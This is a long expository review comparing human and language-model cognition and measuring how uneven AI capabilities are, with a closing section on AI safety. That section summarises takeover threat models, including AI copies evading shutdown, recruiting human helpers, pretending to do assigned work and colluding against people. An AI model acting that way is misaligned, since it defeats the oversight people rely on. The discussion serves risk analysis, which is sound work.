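Research on reading shows that an error pattern may reveal little about its cause. Readers find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than the same sentence with "handle" instead of "knife", although the drawer does the cutting in both. One theory is that when readers reach "cut", they search their memory for a subject that can cut, and the knife is a partial match.

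Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a small network to match this theory. It has a single attention head, the component that carries out one retrieval, so it can look up only one mixture of earlier words for each new word it reads. Its attention showed the kind of interference that people had shown in an experiment. But Ryu and Lewis had earlier found signs of similar interference in GPT-2, whose smallest version has 144 heads working in parallel. Of the two, only the small network has the human limit on retrieval, so a model can make human-like errors without that limit.

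A more demanding test is whether people and models react in the same way when conditions change. In studies that Wang and Sun cite, people suffer less interference when told to forget the earlier items. When Wang and Sun gave models such an instruction, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values per category, and the models' wrong answers then clustered just before the instruction.

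Wang and Sun had much more success with a trick that would mean little to a person. They inserted a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant replied, as if the earlier list belonged to a finished task. With this exchange added, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per category as it normally did at 30 to 45. Asking models to reason first mostly didn't help, and some ran out of space for their answers. All the tests date from before May 5, 2025, so newer models may do better.

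By this test, interference in models is only superficially like the human kind. Belief bias is a closer match, because extra time helps people resist it and writing out steps helps models do the same. But almost any reasoner would improve if it could check its work, so even this similarity is fairly weak evidence of a common mechanism, as are Maia's human-like mistakes in chess.

### Errors that come from learning to predict text

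Some errors can be explained only by how language models learn. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One of their tests was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

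Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why. A model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher has to weigh the evidence from the coded letters against its expectations about text:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer).

If the letters favour the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times as likely to appear in text, the wrong answer comes out five times as likely as the right one. People make a similar mistake when they misread an odd sentence as a sensible one. But a person who knows the cipher and has a pencil can decode the message letter by letter, and then its meaning hardly matters.

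Better reasoning has reduced this problem but not removed it. In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was much more accurate than earlier models, but it still did better and needed less written reasoning when the answer was likely text. A model that can run code can avoid the problem on ciphers by writing a decoder.

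The reversal curse has a different cause. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. If answer probability were the cause, the second question should have been easier, because famous names are more probable in text than obscure ones.

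To rule out other explanations, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, for example that a fictional person had composed a fictional piece of music. When asked who composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Predicting text from left to right teaches a network to produce B after A, but apparently doesn't help it produce A after B. Models can usually use a fact in both directions if it is in the prompt, so the reversal curse affects what they learn in training, not their ability to reason.

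People have a mild version of this limit. Most can say the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and language students often understand a foreign word before they can produce it. But someone who learns that Paris is the capital of France can usually name the country whose capital is Paris without a separate lesson.

Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, largely removed the problem in their tests by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within each name in their normal order. In ordinary training, facts that appear often enough tend to appear in both directions anyway, so the curse matters most for rare facts. The original example has also become harder to use as a test, because so many articles now mention Tom Cruise and his mother together.

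In 2024 many chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two Rs. Language models make such errors because they receive text as tokens, each represented by a number, rather than as letters. "Strawberry" might arrive as two numbers, one for "straw" and one for "berry". To count the Rs, a model must have learned how each token is spelled, which text rarely states. A person who speaks English but has never learned to read would have a similar problem, because hearing a word doesn't reveal its spelling.

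Reasoning models mostly fix this by spelling the word out, which puts each letter in a separate token, and then counting. They can also write code to count the letters. Some researchers have removed the cause instead. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, published in 2024, reads raw bytes without a fixed list of tokens, and Meta reports that it handles spelling tasks better than comparable models that use tokens.

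The causes of other mistakes are harder to identify. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse when the problems included such details.

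Humans make similar errors. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Many of the children combined the numbers and gave an answer. Both the children and the models had probably learned from school exercises in which every number is meant to be used. It seems odd, though, that the same model can also solve advanced mathematics problems, since a person at that level would be unlikely to make the mistake with the kiwis.

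### No lasting learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its training ends. It can use new information from its context window during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the network, so the next one starts from the same point. People with severe damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories, have a partly similar limit. They can follow a conversation and remember their distant past, but they retain almost nothing of what happened that morning.

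Developers could in principle keep training a model as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses what it learned before. This happens because the same parameters store many different things, so changing them for one purpose disturbs the others. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, when they taught a small network addition facts involving the number one, then facts involving the number two, and its knowledge of the first set collapsed.

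People forget too, but learning a new phone number doesn't make them forget arithmetic. An influential theory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995 attributes this to the brain having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which changes slowly and mixes the new material with the old. On this view, forgetting is a problem for any network that stores knowledge in shared connections, and the human brain has evolved a solution that language models lack.

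Developers mostly work around the problem. They retrain or replace models every few months, and many products let a model save notes and search them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills, which are hard to put into words.

A larger context window also helps, but only up to a point. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An employee gains about 2,000 hours of experience in a year, much of it in forms other than text. Wang and Sun's results also suggest that a model may fail to find the latest version of something even when its window has plenty of room.

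### Human limits that language models lack

Experiments that compare people with models also show that people are much weaker in some respects. Emura and Sugawara gave people only sums of two one-digit numbers, because larger sums were too difficult to combine with reading. The models also received sums with numbers of up to 30 digits, although the researchers discarded trials with wrong totals. Of the 33 people they recruited, all with university degrees, only 14 met the accuracy standards for the analysis. Each of those 14 saw 65 sentences in about an hour, while the full set for the models contained 2,560.

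Experimenters keep human sessions short partly because people get tired. A model that receives each question in a new conversation answers the thousandth with the same parameters as the first, so it doesn't get tired or bored. Lampinen and colleagues offered some of their human participants a bonus for correct answers on the card task, in case the others had not been trying, but the bonus made no significant difference.

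Long conversations can produce something that looks like fatigue in a language model, because old material builds up in the context window and interferes with the new. Unlike a tired person, the model does not recover with rest. Starting a new conversation removes the problem immediately, but also discards any useful context from the old one.

People also have narrow recall, and few could quote a page they had just read. A language model can copy long passages from its context window almost perfectly. It can also recall facts from training about far more subjects than anyone could study, but it does this less reliably than it copies, which is one reason for hallucinations. Its memory is unlike any human's, because it can reproduce a long document exactly and yet lose track of which of 20 values came last.

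### What does a human test measure in a machine?

Many of these comparisons use tests that psychologists designed for people. *Jagged Intelligence* objects that such tests make unstated assumptions, such as that the person taking them has not memorised thousands of books and much of the internet. If an assumption is false for a language model, the model's score may not mean what the same score would mean for a person.

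A model that solves a familiar test question may be repeating a published answer. The original card problem, with its D, F, 3 and 7, has appeared in textbooks and articles for over 50 years. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems for this reason. Poddar and colleagues adapted theirs from published psychology experiments, so models could more easily have memorised the answers, although the team also created versions with nonsense words.

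Scoring can distort results too. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer, after correcting for how likely that answer was without the question. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid. The other models still showed belief bias, so the main finding held, but the uncorrected scores alone would have given a very different picture of how well the models reason.

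A test may be connected to different abilities in people and in machines. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short memory test because people who do well on it tend to do well on related tasks. For example, people with a larger working memory also resist interference better. The nearest equivalent of memory span in a language model is probably the length of its context window, but Wang and Sun found that window length had no significant effect on resistance to interference once they took model size into account. A psychologist who relied on human data to predict a model's resistance to interference from how much it could hold would therefore have been wrong.

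This objection applies to failures as well as successes. A person who can't count the Rs in "strawberry" probably can't read well, but a model that makes the same mistake may still write good essays. *Jagged Intelligence* recommends using methods from research on babies and animals. Those researchers can't assume that a subject understands a task as an adult would, so they design control conditions to rule out other explanations. Wang and Sun's fixed-length lists are one such control. Another is Emura and Sugawara's condition in which models could ignore the sums. In four of the seven models, this condition showed that an apparently human response to mental effort was mostly a response to clutter.

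## How uneven are current systems, and is the unevenness shrinking?

To measure how uneven a system is overall, researchers need scores on many skills, a common scale, and a human baseline for each skill. They have only recently begun to combine all three, and their results depend heavily on which skills they choose.

The use of "jagged" to describe AI abilities comes from a 2023 study of office work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The researchers called the frontier jagged because tasks that seemed about equally difficult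 to people could fall on either side of it. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" for the models themselves, because a model could solve hard mathematics problems and still get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

### A jaggedness index

Neither use of the word came with a number. A team at Google DeepMind supplied one in January 2026: Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, express a model's score x on each task in human standard deviations,

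z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the human average on that task and σ is the human standard deviation. They then clip the result, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across N tasks:

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N).

The index measures how uneven a model's performance is relative to people's, regardless of its overall level. A model that is two standard deviations above people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two below at everything.

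Their worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition, has 15 problems, and the human standard deviation is 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the standard deviation is 22.8 percentage points. The last row of the table, for a perfect score, is an addition to their example.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | z, mathematics | z, visual reasoning | Index |
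|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect score | 15 | 100% | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50. It fell by about 0.6 in the next model because visual reasoning improved by 1.5 standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.3. However, Gemini 3 Pro was already within one problem of full marks in mathematics, so it had little room to improve. Any model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however unequal its abilities.

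Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to prove much. The indices also depend on the choice of baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from students who qualified for the AIME, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more general group. Most adults would solve almost none of the AIME problems. If they were the mathematics baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26.

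Clipping keeps one extreme score from dominating the index, but it can hide unevenness in very strong systems. Suppose a system scores 2 at planning and 8 at arithmetic. After clipping, its scores are 2 and 3 and its index is 0.5. If both abilities then improve by one standard deviation, the clipped scores are 3 and 3 and the index is 0, although the system is still six standard deviations better at arithmetic than at planning. Once every score reaches 3, the index is 0 no matter how much the unclipped scores differ. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest a median-based measure as an alternative.

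The human average has an index of 0 by definition, but individual people don't. If people's scores on different skills have a correlation of 0.4 and follow a normal distribution, a typical person's index across many skills is about √(1 − 0.4), or 0.77. On two tasks, about one person in ten would have scores as far apart as Gemini 3 Pro's, and fewer than one in a hundred would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A moderate index is therefore not inhuman in itself. However, people have many different patterns of strengths and weaknesses, and supporting the different-profile view requires evidence that AI systems share the same unfamiliar pattern.

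### What the profiles look like

*A Definition of AGI* gives two OpenAI models up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, where 10 is the level of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
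| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, but its scores were more uneven. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, whereas it fell between the two Gemini models. GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities but still scored zero for storing new memories, because its network doesn't learn from its conversations. The scale also hides some of the unevenness in both models. It stops at 10, so a model with far more knowledge than any person gets no extra credit, and four of GPT-4's scores were already at zero, the lowest possible score.

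The percentile profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose would partly avoid this upper limit, but the three examples they published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems. The researchers report large gaps in the tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. The researchers also warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

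*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) profiles real systems with existing benchmarks. The researchers had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of 19,535 questions demands of various capabilities. Many capabilities tended to be needed for the same questions, so the researchers merged them into eight. They then inferred each system's level c in each capability from the questions it got right and wrong.

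In their model, the margin on a capability is c − d, where c is the system's level and d is the question's demand. The smallest margins largely decide whether the system succeeds. A system with a level of 5.6 for knowledge and 0.3 for keeping track of objects has margins of 3.6 and −1.7 on a question that demands 2 of each. Its extra knowledge hardly helps, because losing track of the objects is enough to produce a wrong answer.

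| Capability | Average level of six systems | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
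| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

All six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had profiles of much the same shape. Levels differed more between capabilities than between systems, so knowing which capability a task needs is more informative than knowing which company made the model. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 4.25 in planning, while the next best reached only 2.37. The systems were much closer in knowledge and language. If newer models gain mostly where older ones were weak, their profiles should become flatter, at least on this scale.

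But the scale has no human baseline. The raters judged demands within each capability, so a 3 for planning need not be as hard for people as a 3 for social cognition. Prunty and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The raw accuracies are also much closer together than the inferred levels, so a good part of the spread comes from the statistical model. That model was least able to separate the three lowest capabilities from the others. The study is fairly good evidence that these systems resemble one another, but weaker evidence about how much any of them differs from people.

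### One general factor and a non-human profile

Other researchers find that models are surprisingly even. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, whatever their subject. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between pairs in different categories.

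Principal component analysis measures how much of this agreement a single number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call the shared component *g*, or general intelligence.

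Some studies find a stronger general factor in models than in people.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence tests, typical range | – | Many | 40–60% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
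| *CogBattery* | 54 | Human cognitive tasks | 39% |

The human range and the 90% come from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which notes that the high figure partly reflects the years the sample covers. Early models do badly on every test and late ones do well on every test, so scores on any two tests will correlate in a sample that covers several years. A study of people that mixed toddlers with adults would find a very strong general factor for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about time.

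The choice of tests matters at least as much. The 75% comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which concludes that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing. *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks that psychologists give to people, and its first component explained only 39%. That component correlated strongly with model size (about 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which it interprets as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such analyses can reveal the structure of ability only if the tests cover most of its relevant aspects. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI systems may need different ones.

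Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later figure comes from only four models. With so few, even random scores would often produce a first component that explains more than half the variance, so the decline is only suggestive, as Krakauer acknowledges.

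Even a perfect general factor would be compatible with a profile unlike a human's. The following hypothetical models have scores in human standard deviations.

| Model | Knowledge | Planning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −3 | 2 |
| B | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | +3 | −1 | 2 |

Each model is better than the one above it by the same amount at both skills. The correlation between the skills is therefore 1, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet every model is four standard deviations better at knowledge than at planning. Principal component analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each test's average across the models, which removes whatever the models have in common. In real data, this example would look like Prunty and colleagues' result, in which six systems share one uneven profile.

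As in quizbowl, a single general factor can't fit the scores of both people and models. Ordinary people score nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and no better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives four ability scores to every model and to each of nine human "tiers", which range from an average person to a committee of experts. The four-score version predicted held-out results much better than a version with one score.

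By late August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the best models outscored every human tier on scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the subject scored 81.2%. On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably above the average person but below the experts. On long practical tasks, such as fixing software, they were about level with a skilled generalist. The fourth score comes from older question-and-answer tests, which nobody had run on current models.

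These placements are rough. The researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and their analysis produced a single set of skills only after they added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. In four of ten runs, the best models ranked below the average person on abstract puzzles. The models' lead in scientific knowledge is more secure, though it mostly reflects the range of facts they can recall. A person with a doctorate in the relevant field scored only 43% on one chemistry test.

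### ARC-AGI-3: a weakness that closed in six months

The sharpest recent change came on a benchmark built around a human strength. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The system has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and then plan. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a system that succeeds by trying everything scores poorly.

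When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores should be interpreted with some care.

Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

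The technology news site TNW compares the two harnesses in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Much of its remaining weakness was therefore in carrying its earlier work forward, which is close to the memory ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

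The starting score was low partly because the test was designed to be hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version of the benchmark aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A score of 0.50% on such a test shows how severe a weakness can be found by searching for one, but reveals little about how uneven the model was across ordinary tasks. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias in public attention, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more interest. Developers also have more reason to work on well-known weaknesses, so these may be fixed faster than obscure ones.

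ARC's history suggests that weaknesses people can turn into a test are lasting for less time. The first version dates from 2019, and in Morris and colleagues' example Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a standard deviation below people on it in 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, a model went from almost nothing to most of the available score in about six months. If ARC's designers now struggled to find another kind of puzzle that is easy for people and hard for models, that would be better evidence that the unevenness is shrinking than any single score.

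### Task horizons

The trend looks different on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) calculate in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

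Most of METR's tasks involve software and research engineering, so the horizon describes only part of the profile. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites a 2025 METR comparison that found broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains. Similar doubling rates don't make a profile more even. Suppose a model can handle 64-minute programming tasks but only 1-minute tasks of another kind, and both horizons double every six months. After three years, the horizons are about 68 hours and 64 minutes, so the longer one is still 64 times the shorter. The weaker skill has only now reached the stronger one's starting level, and it will stay three years behind as long as both horizons keep doubling at the same rate.

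Whether that lag matters depends on the tasks. A model with a horizon of one minute on its weaker skill can't do much of an office job, but a model with horizons of 68 hours on its stronger skill and about one hour on its weaker one can do a good deal of it. So a weak skill can stop being an obstacle even if the ratio between the skills stays the same.

Mineault and colleagues also measured reliability, by dividing the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. If a model's risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is the length it completes 50% of the time, and the ratio would be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32. Models from GPT-4 onwards have a ratio of about 0.2, so their risk of failure per minute falls somewhat as a task goes on. The ratio for people is 0.04,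 so their risk falls much faster.

These ratios are easier to interpret with a Weibull curve, a standard description of how long things last before they fail. The table assumes that the models and people have the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant risk (0.32) | Current models (0.2) | People (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
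| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |

The models are more reliable than people on tasks well within the models' horizon and much less reliable on tasks far beyond it. Mineault and colleagues attribute the human advantage on long tasks to abilities such as noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. The ratio has stayed near 0.2 while the horizon has grown greatly, so by this measure models have become much more capable but no more humanlike.

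The human figure may have another explanation, because it comes from a group of people with different levels of skill. The less skilled drop out on short tasks, so most of the successes on very long ones come from the most skilled. The group would therefore have a falling failure rate even if each member's rate stayed constant. The value for Mythos is also uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

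Margondai and colleagues report an older result that does point the same way. On a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. Those agents are now out of date, and a current model might well outscore the experts at 32 hours. The comparison still shows that a claim that AI is better than people at AI research means little unless it specifies a time limit.

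### Will the unevenness last?

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it might be a feature of this stage of development. A sufficiently advanced system might find its own weaknesses and train them away. These predictions are easier to judge if we separate a system's weaknesses from its unevenness, since a system can be at least as good as people at every task and still be far better at some tasks than at others.

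Most evidence suggests that particular weaknesses are temporary. Margondai and colleagues report that in late 2023 experts scored 65% on GPQA and the best model scored 39%, but models overtook the experts within about a year. They find that models have repeatedly risen from well below an expert baseline to match or exceed it in one to two years. These cases mostly involve tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Physical work is far behind, and they cite a 2026 figure that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

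Whether the remaining weaknesses will disappear on their own depends on why models have a general factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it helps on all of them. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on all of them.

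Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component of its data. Models that score high on it are good at long practical computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. If the world is contingent, a model's profile will follow its developer's priorities, and skills that nobody pays for will stay weak.

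Mineault and colleagues similarly argue that progress is fast where training data and tests are plentiful and slow where they are scarce. People rarely write down how they notice a mistake or why they abandon a plan, so models have little text from which to learn these skills. In one of their trials, leading models from late 2025 wrote apps for practising simple chess endgames. The code was competent, but the apps usually contained invalid positions, such as one where the side not to move was already in check. A novice programmer would probably have checked that the exercises worked, and the apps had already loaded chess software that could do this.

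This account implies that developers can fix such weaknesses with the right data, but that the data will be hard to get for exactly the skills that are missing. Astra's results are a partial counterexample. Astra improved very quickly at exploring an unfamiliar environment and revising a theory of how it works, which are much like the skills that Mineault and colleagues consider scarce in the data. Their examples also come from models that were several generations old by September 2026.

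*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* projects that, if recent trends continue, models will reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the level of the best human performers by mid-2028. Models were already above every human tier on scientific knowledge, and the projection does not show that lead shrinking. On this forecast, the capability floor, meaning a system's level on its weakest relevant skills, will rise above human level, but the system's mix of strengths and weaknesses will still differ from a human's.

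Giving AI systems a more human mix of strengths and weaknesses would probably take deliberate effort. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity. They expect this to make models less uneven and their failures easier to understand. Linsley and colleagues showed that such an approach can work for one skill by training vision networks to look where people look. The approach is still a proposal for general systems, and the large sets of brain recordings that exist so far mostly cover vision and language, which models already handle well.

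## What does an uneven profile change for AI safety?

An AI system with an uneven profile could become dangerous before or after it becomes useful for safety work, and its average score would be a poor guide to which came first. People who discuss AI risk often treat "human-level" as one threshold for both, assuming that a system below it is too weak to do great harm, while one that reaches it might take control from people or help make other AI systems safe.

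### Can a system be dangerous before it matches people?

A system doesn't need every human skill to cause harm. Morris and colleagues give the example of an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities, which could compromise power grids or banks before defenders were ready. They also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. This lack of common sense could make the system more dangerous, because it might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences.

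But Morris and colleagues also suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control than one that is about equally good at everything. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a system that was strong in only one of them would need people to fill the gaps.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different risks. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each needing a different skill, and fails if any step fails. Two systems have the same average success rate across the steps. Each system can work alone or with a person who takes over the system's weakest step and succeeds at it 90% of the time.

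| System | Average per step | Whole plan, alone | Whole plan, with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 80% on every step | 80% | 33% | 37% |
| Uneven: 99% on four steps, 5% on the fifth | 80% | 5% | 86% |

The uneven system is much less dangerous when it acts alone, but much more dangerous with an accomplice. Weakness at some tasks therefore gives some protection against a system acting by itself, but little against people who misuse it.

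Even the first kind of protection is weaker if the system can keep trying. With about a 5% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would give an over 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker who probes computers over the internet may get that many attempts, but repeated attempts won't help if the same step fails for the same reason every time. A strength can also make up for a missing skill, as when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching far more positions. A system that plans badly could generate thousands of plans, but it would still need a way to tell which ones would work.

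Under their safety frameworks, developers mostly test for particular dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Morris and colleagues would also track the capability floor, because a rising floor may show that a system is becoming able to carry out complex plans. The jaggedness index can't replace either kind of test, since it would be the same whether a system was unusually strong in poetry or in hacking.

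If AI systems had skill profiles like those of humans, as the shared-limits view predicts, dangerous skills would develop alongside ordinary ones, so a single general score would give much better warning of them. But a capable system would also have no weak skill to hold it back. If it could find vulnerabilities as well as an expert, it could probably plan an attack as well as an expert.

### Human ability in large numbers

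A system could also be dangerous if its only advantages over people were speed and the ability to be copied. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes AI systems that can do any work a person could do remotely from a computer, and asks whether they could overthrow humanity if they tried, leaving aside why they might want to.

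Training such a system takes much more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for one copy. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for over 300 million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky compares this number with 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time workers.

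The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. There would be 32 million copies at 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for matching the brain, but only about 320,000 at 10¹⁷, the top of his mechanistic range. Karnofsky says his estimate is cautious overall because he also chose a low figure for training, to fit a system that arrives around 2036. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run on less of it.

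Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them or make it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. He also argues that AI systems owned by rival companies and governments wouldn't keep each other in check if they were willing to cooperate against people. Their willingness to cooperate is a large assumption, and he doesn't try to establish it in the essay.

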